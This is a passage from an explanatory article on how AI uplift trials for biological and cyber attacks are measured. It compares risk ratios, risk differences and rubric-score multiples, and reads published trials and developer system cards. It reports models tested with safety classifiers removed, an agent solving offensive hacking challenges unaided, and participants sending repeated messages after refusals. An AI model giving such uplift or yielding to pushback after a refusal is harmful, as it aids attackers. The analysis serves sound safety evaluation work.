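Another option is to report only the risk difference, which *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists among current recommendations for trials with a zero in the control group. The difference can always be calculated, but its textbook interval, the Wald interval, is unreliable when the control arm has no successes. It estimates each arm's uncertainty from the observed success rate, so it treats the control arm's true rate as if it were known to be exactly zero. For the invented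 trial, the Wald interval is 0.2 to 10.2 points, which excludes "no effect". Newcombe's interval, one of the better ones that Fagerland and colleagues describe, is −0.6 to 12.6 points.

### When the prior decides

Bayesian methods can handle a zero without any special correction because they combine the data with a prior, the researcher's starting range of plausible values. A common choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which has the same effect as having already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. Two popular versions are Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely, and Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Statisticians call both "noninformative" because they are supposed to have little influence on the result.

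When no one in the control arm succeeds, the data cannot determine the risk ratio on their own, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If researchers use a Beta(1, 1) prior for both arms of the invented trial, the median risk ratio is about 6.6, with a 95% credible interval of 0.9 to 190. With Beta(0.5, 0.5), the median is about 18 and the interval runs from 1.2 to more than 8,000. Cochrane warns in its training slides that noninformative priors can dominate the results when events are rare.

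Winkler and colleagues object that both priors give a 50% chance to success rates above one half. That is implausible for a rare side effect, or for a task that researchers chose because novices can hardly ever do it. They recommend basing the prior on what is already known. For the contrast agent, they used the old agent's risk and got an upper limit of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Uplift researchers have less prior information to use. The experts and forecasters surveyed by Hong and colleagues expected almost twice the success rate that the control arm achieved, so a prior based on their views would have been too high.

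Greenland and colleagues put the prior on the odds ratio itself. For the leukaemia study, they assumed a 95% chance that the true odds ratio lay between 1/39 and 39, which lowered the estimate from 57 to 11.6. Widening the range to between 1/648 and 648 gave an estimate of 22. For results of 0 of 76 and 4 of 77, the same two priors give odds ratios of about 5 and 9.

The narrower range is easy to defend in medicine, where few treatments or exposures multiply a risk by 40, but harder to defend for AI uplift. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 50% is an odds ratio of 99, and safety researchers run these trials partly to find out whether AI has effects that large. A prior that gives such an effect very low probability would shrink the estimate in the case they care about most.

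### How many people a trial needs

More participants would solve most of these problems, but the numbers are daunting. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The term in square brackets reflects how much the two success rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the risk difference.

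For a rise from 20% to 40%, the square brackets contain 0.16 + 0.24, or 0.4, and the denominator is 0.04. Their quotient is 10, and multiplying it by 7.84 gives about 80 people per arm. Here are the approximate numbers for two kinds of effect at three baselines:

| Success without AI | People per arm to detect a doubling | People per arm to detect a gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 1,090 |
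| 1% | 2,300 | 210 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 155 |

As the baseline falls, a doubling becomes harder to detect because it amounts to fewer percentage points, while a gain of 5 percentage points becomes easier to detect because success rates near zero vary less by chance. So saying that a trial was too small means little unless researchers also say what size of effect they had in mind and whether it was absolute or relative. With a 1% baseline, a trial with about 100 novices per arm could miss a doubling and still have a good chance of detecting a rise to 10%.

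When success is rare, the ability to detect a doubling depends far more on the number of successes than on the number of participants. The number of participants needed in each arm is roughly 23.5 divided by the baseline success rate, so the expected number of successes is about 24 in the control arm and 47 in the AI arm, whatever the baseline.

Most uplift studies fall far short of the larger figures. Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers about 16 studies. These ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. With 110 people split equally between two arms, a trial has 80% power to detect a doubling only if at least a quarter of people succeed without AI.

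### Easier tasks, partial scores and pooling

If researchers cannot recruit thousands of people, the simplest way to get more successes is to choose an easier proxy task. Raising the baseline from 1% to 20% cuts the number of people needed to detect a doubling from 2,300 per arm to 80. But the easier task may leave out the step where most real attempts fail, and AI might help with everything except that step. A higher baseline also lowers the maximum possible risk ratio, which is 5 when the baseline is 20%. Researchers then have to assume how an effect on the easy task carries over to the hard one.

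Researchers can also score partial progress, so that someone who completes four steps out of six scores higher than someone who completes one. Every participant then contributes information, even if nobody finishes. But the trial no longer measures success, since AI could move many people from step one to step four without helping anyone finish.

Pooling several tasks is the third way to get more data from the same people. If 76 people in the control arm each attempt five tasks, they make 380 attempts. These contain less information than 380 attempts by different people, because someone who is good at one task is likely to be good at others. Pooling assumes that AI has a similar effect on all the tasks, or at least that the effects vary around a meaningful average. A pooled estimate for a typical task, like the one by Hong and colleagues, does not show how AI affects the chance of completing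 a whole sequence of tasks.

Pooling whole trials is standard in medicine, and Deeks and colleagues say it may be the only way to get reliable evidence about rare outcomes. They advise against the most common methods, which average the ratios from each trial, because these perform badly when many trials have an arm with no events. They favour Peto's method when event rates are below 1%. It compares the number of events in the treated group with the number expected if the treatment did nothing, and it needs no correction for zeros, but it works best when the arms are similar in size and the effect is not exceptionally large. For very large effects at event rates around 1%, they prefer methods such as logistic regression or the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which combines counts across trials before dividing. Pooling risk differences avoids dividing by zero, but it gives confidence intervals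 that are too wide and has little power to detect real effects.

Medical trials that are pooled usually test the same drug. Uplift trials test whichever AI models are available at the time, on different tasks and with different participants. A pooled estimate of uplift could therefore include enough successes to be precise but describe a mixture of AI systems that are no longer in use.

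## Published trials read on both scales

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the easiest published trial to read on both scales, because they calculated a risk difference and a risk ratio for every task. Active Site, a non-profit, ran it in the summer of 2025. The AI arm used models without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The registered main measure was a difference, but the paper's main figure plots ratios and its abstract describes the pooled effect as a 1.4-fold increase. The differences are in a table at the back.

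Four of 77 people completed the three core tasks with AI, compared with 5 of 76 without it. The difference is −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), and the ratio is 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62). The completion rate was slightly lower with AI, but two more successes in the AI arm would have changed the difference to 1.2 points and the ratio to 1.18.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported the result as counts, which is a good short description because it shows readers how few people the result depends on. It also reported that AI gave "no significant uplift", which is easy to misread as no uplift. The intervals show how much uplift the trial could have missed, which looks very different on the two scales. In absolute terms, AI could have helped at most about 7 more novices in every 100 to finish, while in relative terms it could have multiplied their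 chances by as much as 2.6.

The abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This fairly summarizes the absolute difference, at least for these tasks and eight weeks of work, but it is too strong for the ratio because the trial could not rule out a doubling of the completion rate.

### The planned gain and the planned ratio

When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of 21.6 points and a ratio of 2.15. The forecasters in the companion survey expected 12% and 27%, a gain of 15 points and a ratio of 2.25. The confidence interval for the difference has an upper limit of 6.9 points, which excludes both expected gains, but the interval for the ratio includes both expected ratios.

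The reason is that far fewer people succeeded without AI than expected. The absolute gain equals the baseline success rate multiplied by (ratio − 1), so a ratio of 2.15 means 21.6 more successes per 100 people when the baseline is 18.8%, but only 7.6 more when it is 6.6%.

The trial does not exclude a ratio of 2.15, although even 7.6 is slightly above the upper limit of 6.9, because 5 successes out of 76 is only an estimate of the baseline. If the true success rates were 3.7% without AI and 7.9% with it, which gives the planned ratio, the researchers could expect about three completions in the control arm and six in the AI arm. Getting five and four instead would be unlikely, but not rare enough to rule the ratio out.

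The same thing happened with the separate tasks. The planners had assumed a success rate for each arm on each core task, so it is possible to check every assumption against the results:

| | Planned rates, without and with AI | Planned gain | 95% interval for the gain | Planned ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 18.8% and 40.4% | 21.6 points | −9.9 to 6.9 | 2.15 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
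| Cell culture | 53% and 58% | 5 points | −1.8 to 28.1 | 1.09 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% and 85.5% | 27 points | −14.9 to 9.2 | 1.46 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 42% and 63% | 21 points | −5.2 to 17.8 | 1.50 | 0.72 to 3.29 |

Cell culture was the only task with a baseline close to the planned one, and the results fit both the planned gain and the planned ratio. In the other three rows, the baseline was less than half what the planners had assumed, and the results exclude the planned gain but not the planned ratio in all three.

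So the trial is strong evidence against the planners' forecast of how many more novices would succeed, but weak evidence about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. Someone who had predicted that AI would roughly double those chances would have little reason to change their mind.

### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues say that their trial was underpowered because so few people completed the tasks. They estimate that, at the observed baseline, it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. These figures are useful because they don't depend on the observed effect. Power calculated from the observed effect would mostly have restated the P value.

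The next table shows both odds ratios converted to the other scales, along with the planned ratio and the planned gain. The chances of detecting the planned ratio and gain are approximations from the standard formula for comparing two proportions, using the researchers' planned one-sided test at the 5% level.

| True effect, if the baseline is 6.6% | Success with AI | Gain | Risk ratio | Chance of detecting it |
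|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio of 2 | 12.3% | 5.8 points | 1.9 | 36% |
| Planned risk ratio | 14.1% | 7.6 points | 2.15 | about 46% |
| Odds ratio of 3 | 17.4% | 10.9 points | 2.65 | 73% |
| Planned gain | 28.2% | 21.6 points | 4.3 | about 98% |

The researchers chose the size of the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. The low baseline cut the chance of detecting the expected doubling of the success rate to about half of that, but raised the chance of detecting the expected gain of 20 percentage points to almost 100%. The trial was therefore underpowered to detect the doubling, but not the gain.

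Because there were few completions, the researchers also replaced their registered test, which relies on a large-sample approximation, with Fisher's exact test. They made this change before they learned who was in which arm. Fisher's exact test gave a one-sided P value of 0.759 for the core tasks.

### The task that AI helped with most

The participants had five tasks: the three core ones, measuring small volumes of liquid accurately (micropipetting), and working out how much RNA was in a sample (RNA quantification). The counts in this table follow from the published success rates, differences and ratios.

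| Task | Without AI (of 76) | With AI (of 77) | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 | 63 | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 | 14 | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
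| RNA quantification | 5 | 8 | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

AI helped most with cell culture when measured by difference, with 11 more people succeeding. RNA quantification ranks fourth by difference, with three more people succeeding, but first by ratio, where cell culture ranks third. The paper's main figure plots ratios, so a reader who looks only at that figure will see cell culture as one of the smaller effects, although it accounts for more extra successes than the other four tasks combined.

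The baselines explain most of this. More than half the control arm passed the cell culture task, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with AI had passed. For RNA quantification, it could have reached 15. Cell culture ranks first again by odds ratio, at 1.8, with virus production and RNA quantification both at about 1.65.

Chance could easily have produced either ranking, since all ten intervals include "no effect". The interval widths are more informative. On the difference scale, cell culture has the widest interval of the five and RNA quantification has the narrowest. On the ratio scale, RNA quantification has by far the widest, with an upper limit almost eight times the lower one. When success is rare, a trial of this size can estimate the gain fairly precisely but the ratio only very roughly.

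The strongest evidence of any benefit concerns cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it. That is a difference of 17.2 percentage points (1.5 to 31.8) and a ratio of 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63), so both intervals exclude "no effect". People with AI also finished the task about six days sooner on average. However, people decided whether to keep attending, so the comparison no longer has the full protection of random assignment. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

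The baseline success rate also depends on the pass mark. After the trial, but before anyone knew who was in which arm, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. With a stricter mark, fewer participants in both arms would have succeeded, so the ratio between the arms could have been larger but would have been estimated less precisely.

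Hong and colleagues also tracked partial progress. They divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached the step. For each task, they estimated an odds ratio for getting further through the steps, and the probability that it was above 1 ranged from 81% to 96%. They describe this odds ratio as showing "how much more likely" people with AI were to reach a later step, but many people reached the early steps, so the odds ratio could be far from the risk ratio.

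### The "typical" task and the 2.6-fold limit

The researchers decided to pool the five tasks in a Bayesian model only after seeing the results. The model estimates AI's effect on each task partly from that task's results and partly from results on the other four, an approach called partial pooling. It also allows for differences in skill between participants.

Pooling reversed the direction of the main result. The counts for the core tasks give a ratio of 0.79, but the model's estimate is 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is higher because the AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, and the model uses those results as evidence about the core tasks too. If AI is good at some tasks and poor at others, the estimate is less informative about the core sequence than the count of the nine people who completed it.

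The better-known figure of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62) is for a "typical" task. This is a hypothetical sixth task, drawn from the same range of difficulty and AI benefit as the five real ones and attempted by new participants from the same population. Five tasks are a small sample for estimating that range. Under the model, the probability that AI would help with such a task is 85.5%.

The absolute gain implied by a ratio for a typical task depends on the baseline. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, it would add 2.8 percentage points on a task with a baseline of 6.6%, but 23 points at cell culture's higher baseline. The upper limit of 2.62 could not apply to cell culture, since it would mean a success rate of 145%.

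Hong and colleagues say that the upper limit excludes average effects on a task of more than 2.6-fold, and that this can ground policy discussions that have relied mostly on theory. The trial does not set the same limit for a whole biological attack, mainly because an attack takes many steps. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9. If it multiplied the chance by 2.62 at each step, the overall ratio would be 18.

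Steps are rarely independent, however. In the trial, people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others, so multiplying the success rates gives too low an estimate of how many people would complete all three core tasks. For the control arm, the estimate is 1.2%, or about one person out of 76, but five people completed all three. The same calculation for the AI arm gives between one and two people, but four succeeded.

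A single difficult step can also cancel out AI's help with the others. Fourteen people produced virus with AI and nine without it, but only four of the 14 completed the whole core sequence, compared with five of the nine in the control arm. AI gave its worst help on cloning, because the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences. A model that fixed this weakness might greatly increase the number of people who finish, even if its average effect per task rose only a little.

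The trial also left out much of what a real project would involve, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and carrying the product of one task into the next. Participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The researchers warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

### A pilot with ten people

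*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had only the internet and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone who failed could try a second time. The paper lists what happened to each participant, so readers can calculate any measure they like:

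| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 (−16 to 73) | 3.0 (0.5 to 20) |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 (−31 to 60) | 1.3 (0.6 to 3.1) |
| Laboratory test found the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 (−32 to 60) | 1.5 (0.4 to 5.5) |

The intervals are rough because each arm had only five people. "AI tripled the success rate" and "two more people out of five succeeded with AI" both accurately describe this trial. If AI had made no difference, the AI arm would still have had at least three of the four first-attempt successes about 26% of the time.

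The last two rows have the same difference but different ratios, because one fewer person in each arm passed the laboratory test. Printing the individual results also lets readers catch an inconsistency. According to the text, one control participant succeeded on the second attempt, but the table shows two, which matches the text's own total of three.

In this pilot, an expert helped participants continue when they got stuck. This probably raised the success rate without AI, since some people in the control arm would otherwise have stopped. The paper says that the control arm's success should not be taken as "ground truth".

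The researchers concluded from this that a good task is one that "very few to zero" people in the control arm can complete, because a trial cannot detect uplift if most people succeed without AI. This is good advice for the risk difference, since a baseline near zero leaves room for a gain of almost 100 percentage points and reduces chance variation. But it is bad advice for the risk ratio, because the ideal task by this standard is one that nobody in the control arm completes, and the ratio is then undefined.

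They also suggest making tasks harder, for example with less time, missing materials or mislabelled samples. If AI helps people cope with such obstacles, researchers could turn a modest ratio into a large one by adding more of them. A large ratio from such a trial would partly reflect how hard the researchers had made the task, and would apply to real attackers only if those attackers faced similar obstacles.

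### Gains without baselines in a cyber trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND, an American think-tank, to run a trial of cyber attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked hacking challenges, between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

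On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. The gains in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. RAND's summary reports the gains but not the completion rates with and without AI, so AI could, for example, have multiplied the novices' rate by 10 (from 2% to 20%) or by 1.4 (from 50% to 68%).

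The novices probably had a larger ratio as well as a larger gain, so the finding that AI helped them more probably holds on both scales. The ratio minus 1 equals the gain divided by the baseline. The technical participants' gain was less than a third of the novices', so their ratio could be larger only if their baseline was also less than a third of the novices'. Technical people are unlikely to be that much worse than novices at hacking without AI. The odds ratio could still be larger for the technical group if nearly all of them succeeded.

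For speed, the summary reports multiples instead. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither result is statistically significant. Both also compare only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. For instance, if AI enabled weaker novices to finish, but slowly, the average speed-up would understate how much it helped the stronger ones.

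Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. The summary does not give exact numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that one of 78 people in each arm had completed a chain. The difference in completion rates would be zero, with an interval of about 6 percentage points either way. The ratio of the rates would be 1, with an interval from 0.06 to 16. This result would be good evidence that AI did not enable large numbers of people to complete the chain, but almost no evidence about whether it multiplied their chances.

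AI seemed to help novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people enough basic skill and motivation to keep going. As the laboratory trial also showed, an early gain does not always lead to better final results.

The cyber trial measured the uplift from models with safeguards and the laboratory trial measured it from models without safety classifiers, which limits any comparison between the two trials. In the cyber trial, half the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more further messages.

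### The same tasks with newer models

Both larger trials tested AI models from 2025, and later work suggests that the trials' results quickly became outdated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes an analysis of the laboratory participants' conversations with AI, which found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Joe Torres, one of the laboratory trial's senior researchers, also told Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. More accurate advice should lead to more successes, but accuracy alone is not enough to calculate a difference or ratio between success rates. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* has a similar limitation because its experts graded written attack plans.

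The change was larger in the cyber tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models work on a computer by themselves. They used simple prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours and almost never completed the harder chains.

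This was not an uplift trial, because no novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find the program daunting to install and run. The target systems also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. But the earlier control arm still shows how rarely people completed the hard chains without AI.

Suppose a new trial gave Claude Code to 78 novices and 70 of them completed a hard chain. The gain would be between 87 and 90 percentage points whether two, one or none of the 78 people in the control arm succeeded, but the ratio would be 35 with two successes, 70 with one and undefined with none.

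## Why a ratio of scores is not a ratio of success rates

An AI developer can calculate a multiple even when nobody in a trial succeeds, by scoring participants' written plans instead of counting successes. Experts mark each plan against a rubric, which lists what a good plan should contain and the points for each item. The multiple is the average score in the AI arm divided by the average score in the control arm. Plans that would never work still earn points, so the control arm's average is rarely zero and the ratio is almost always defined.

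In such a trial, "2× uplift" means that the plans written with AI earned twice as many points on average as those written without it. The chance of writing a workable plan need not have doubled as well. It could have risen a hundredfold, stayed at zero or even fallen.

Most of the published multiples of this kind come from Anthropic. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists a trial only for Anthropic.

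### How free points change the ratio

Suppose the control arm scores 30 out of 100 on average and the AI arm scores 60, a ratio of 2. The graders then remove 20 points' worth of rubric items that every participant gets right. The same plans now score 10 and 40, a ratio of 4. If the graders had instead added another 20 points that every participant earns, the ratio would have fallen to 1.6.

| Change to the rubric | Score without AI | Score with AI | Ratio | Difference |
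|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 20 points that everyone earns | 10 | 40 | 4 | 30 points |
| None | 30 | 60 | 2 | 30 points |
| Add 20 points that everyone earns | 50 | 80 | 1.6 | 30 points |

The plans and the difference in points are the same in all three rows, but the ratio changes with the number of easy items in the rubric.

Ratios of scores can mislead in the same way as ratios of temperatures. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because 0°C is only the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. A ratio only makes sense on a scale whose zero means none of the quantity being measured. Success rates have such a zero, because a rate of 0% means nobody succeeded.

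A blank page would score zero on a rubric, but people with no chance of building a weapon would score higher, because they would look things up and get some of the answers right. If they typically scored 20, a score of 20 would indicate no real ability, and the two arms in the example would be 10 and 40 points above that.

Taking the difference between scores has a weaker requirement, that each point be worth the same, but rubrics often fail this too. A rubric may give ten points for background facts that make no difference to whether a plan works, and the same ten points for a step that everyone else gets wrong and that decides whether it works. A gain of 30 points could therefore be trivial or decisive, depending on which points were gained.

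### The weapons-planning trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes the company's tests of the two models, reports a trial of this kind. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

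The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic gives the uplift, the ratio of each AI group's average score to the control group's, as 1.70× and 2.53× respectively. It also reports that all participants hit critical failures, errors serious enough to stop a plan from working. If a workable plan is one without critical failures, the success rate was zero in every group, so the ratio of success rates was undefined and the difference was zero, despite the higher scores with AI.

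The ratio of scores is also uncertain because the groups are so small. The average scores of the control group and the Opus 4 group each have a margin of ±13 points. If that margin is a 95% confidence interval, the interval for the ratio is about 1.4 to 4.4. If it is the standard deviation of individual scores, the interval for the ratio is about 1.7 to 3.6.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of 5× or more, or "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk, while uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. Both versions of the interval for Opus 4 include 2.8. Anthropic judged the 2.53× result too close to rule out the danger and released the model with stricter safeguards.

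No group could have reached the upper level in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. If raw uplift means the difference between the average scores, perfect plans would have given 0.75, which is also too low. Yet a different rubric could have brought the actual plans to the upper level. If 16 of every 100 points were ones that anybody would earn, removing them would change the scores from 25 and 63 to 9 and 47, a ratio of 5.2.

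Anthropic attributes these levels to its "threat analysis" but does not show how it derived them. Elsewhere in the document, it says it uses a probabilistic model to estimate how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. If the 5× came from such a model, it was probably a multiple of the chance that an attack succeeds, and Anthropic then applied a similar figure to scores for written plans.

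The company calls this conservative because written plans are a much weaker test than real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. AI may indeed help people less in the lab than on paper. But this is conservative only if the ratio of scores is at least as large as the ratio of real success rates, and the ratio of scores could easily be much smaller.

### The virology trials

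A later trial used a harder task and better-qualified participants. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhD-level training wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, which listed 18 possible critical failures. Ten participants had the model and eleven had only the internet.

The group with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, and Anthropic gives the uplift as 1.97×, so the control group must have scored about 0.34. The protocols written with AI still had 5.8 critical failures on average, when even one would probably have made a protocol useless. (Anthropic later gave the average as 5.6.)

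Before the trial, Anthropic registered two results that it would regard as important signals: uplift of more than 2×, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The trial narrowly missed the first, but might not have with a different time limit. Participants had four days, up from two in an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic says the extra time raised the control group's score. The published figures imply that this score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34.

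Suppose the extra two days also added 0.065 to the scores of the people with AI. With a two-day limit, they would have scored about 0.60 and the control group 0.27, a ratio of 2.2. The trial would have exceeded the 2× threshold even though the gain from AI was the same. Extra time probably did not help both groups equally, but the example shows how a change that benefits everyone can lower the ratio, just as easy rubric points do.

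The newer model's increase in uplift over Opus 4 also looks smaller as a ratio than as a difference. The ratio rose only from 1.82× to 1.97×, but the number of points AI added rose by half, from about 22 out of 100 in the earlier trial to about 33 in the later one.

Anthropic describes another protocol-writing trial, with 18 possible critical failures, for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it did not release generally. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. They had 16 hours of working time over three days. Protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. These figures compare two AI models and don't include the result without AI.

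Anthropic says that the protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than the control group's, but it does not state a multiple. No participant produced a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6. Here are the main results from the three trials:

| Trial and model | Average score without AI | Average score with AI | Ratio | Difference | Plans free of critical failures |
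|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning, Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | 17 points | none |
| Weapons planning, Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | 38 points | none |
| Virology, Opus 4.5 | about 34% | 67% | 1.97 | 33 points | none reported |
| Virology, Mythos Preview | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | 0 of 12 |

Anthropic registered a threshold of 4.5 critical failures for the Opus 4.5 virology trial but set it at 1.8 for the Mythos Preview trial. An average of 4.3 would have met only the first threshold. The company may have had good reasons for the change, since the two trials informed decisions about different threats.

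### From fewer errors to workable plans

Critical failures are a better guide to success than total scores, because a protocol with no critical failures should work, at least in theory. But the average number of critical failures does not determine how many people make none.

One simple way to relate the average number of failures to the chance of a flawless protocol is to assume that failures are independent and that their number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events. If the average is *m*, the chance of no failures is e^(−m), which is 0.14% for an average of 6.6 and 1.4% for an average of 4.3. Reducing the average by about a third therefore raises the chance of a flawless protocol tenfold, an absolute gain of 1.2 percentage points.

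The tenfold figure is very uncertain, even if the Poisson assumption is correct. With groups of 10 and 12, the 95% interval for the fall in the average number of failures is about 0.3 to 4.3. That corresponds to multiplying the chance of a flawless protocol by about 1.4 to 70.

The ratio of success rates also depends on the choice of statistical model. A Poisson count has no maximum, but these protocols could have at most 18 critical failures. If each of the 18 were equally likely and independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be (1 − m/18)^18, where m is the average number of critical failures. That chance is 0.03% for an average of 6.6 and 0.7% for an average of 4.3. The ratio is then 27, compared with 10 under the Poisson model, and the gain is 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.2.

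Real failures are neither independent nor equally likely. If one step is so difficult that everybody gets it wrong, nobody will write a workable protocol, however much the average improves. Alternatively, the failures might be concentrated in a few very poor protocols, with the rest nearly perfect. An average of 4.3 failures out of 18 is mathematically compatible with any success rate from 0% to 76%.

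The results for Mythos Preview hint that the Poisson model overestimates the success rate. The model predicts that 38% of protocols would have fewer than four critical failures, or four to five of the twelve. Anthropic reports that only two did. The number of failures therefore seems to vary less between participants than the model assumes. If so, fewer than 1.4% of protocols would have no critical failures. But twelve participants are too few to be sure. From the count alone, 0 successes out of 12 is compatible with a success rate as high as 22%.

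Average scores and success rates can even move in opposite directions. For example, two of the ten people in a control arm might write workable plans that score 90 while the other eight score 15, for an average of 30. In the AI arm, all ten might write plans that score 60 but contain the same fatal mistake. The ratio of scores is then 2, although the success rate has fallen from 20% to zero.

The opposite case would be more dangerous. If everyone scores 90 without AI but fails because of a single fatal gap, and AI fills the gap and raises every score to 95, the success rate rises from zero to 100% while the ratio of scores is 1.06. A developer relying on that ratio would see almost no uplift.

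### Differences, grades and counts

OpenAI's 2024 study *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported GPT-4's effect as differences in score. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Experts graded their answers on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant.

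A reader can't mistake "0.88 points out of 10" for a multiple of the chance of success. The figure would also have been the same if the graders had given everyone an extra point. But its meaning still depends on every point being worth the same, and a rise from 7 to 8 could matter far more than a rise from 2 to 3.

Anthropic avoids this problem in another of its tests of Mythos Preview, in which more than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 1 is comparable to a junior specialist and 4 to a world-leading expert. A rating of 4 does not mean four times as much help as a rating of 1, and the step from 3 to 4 may be much bigger than the step from 1 to 2. Anthropic reports the median and counts of the high ratings, which require only that the ratings be in the right order. The median was 2, only two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

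Anthropic also used a count for a separate trial, in which ten biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview's help. Anthropic would have considered it notable if even one plan had been both credibly executable and substantially improved by the model, but no plan met both conditions. This count measures successes instead of points, but with ten people it cannot exclude a success rate of 25%.

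The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that AI makes non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than the internet alone does. A protocol is either feasible or not, so this multiple compares how often people succeeded at the writing task, whereas Anthropic's multiples compare average scores.

That solves the problem of the arbitrary zero, but a multiple alone still doesn't show how many more people could write a feasible protocol. Readers need the two success rates to work that out.

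### The case for scoring plans

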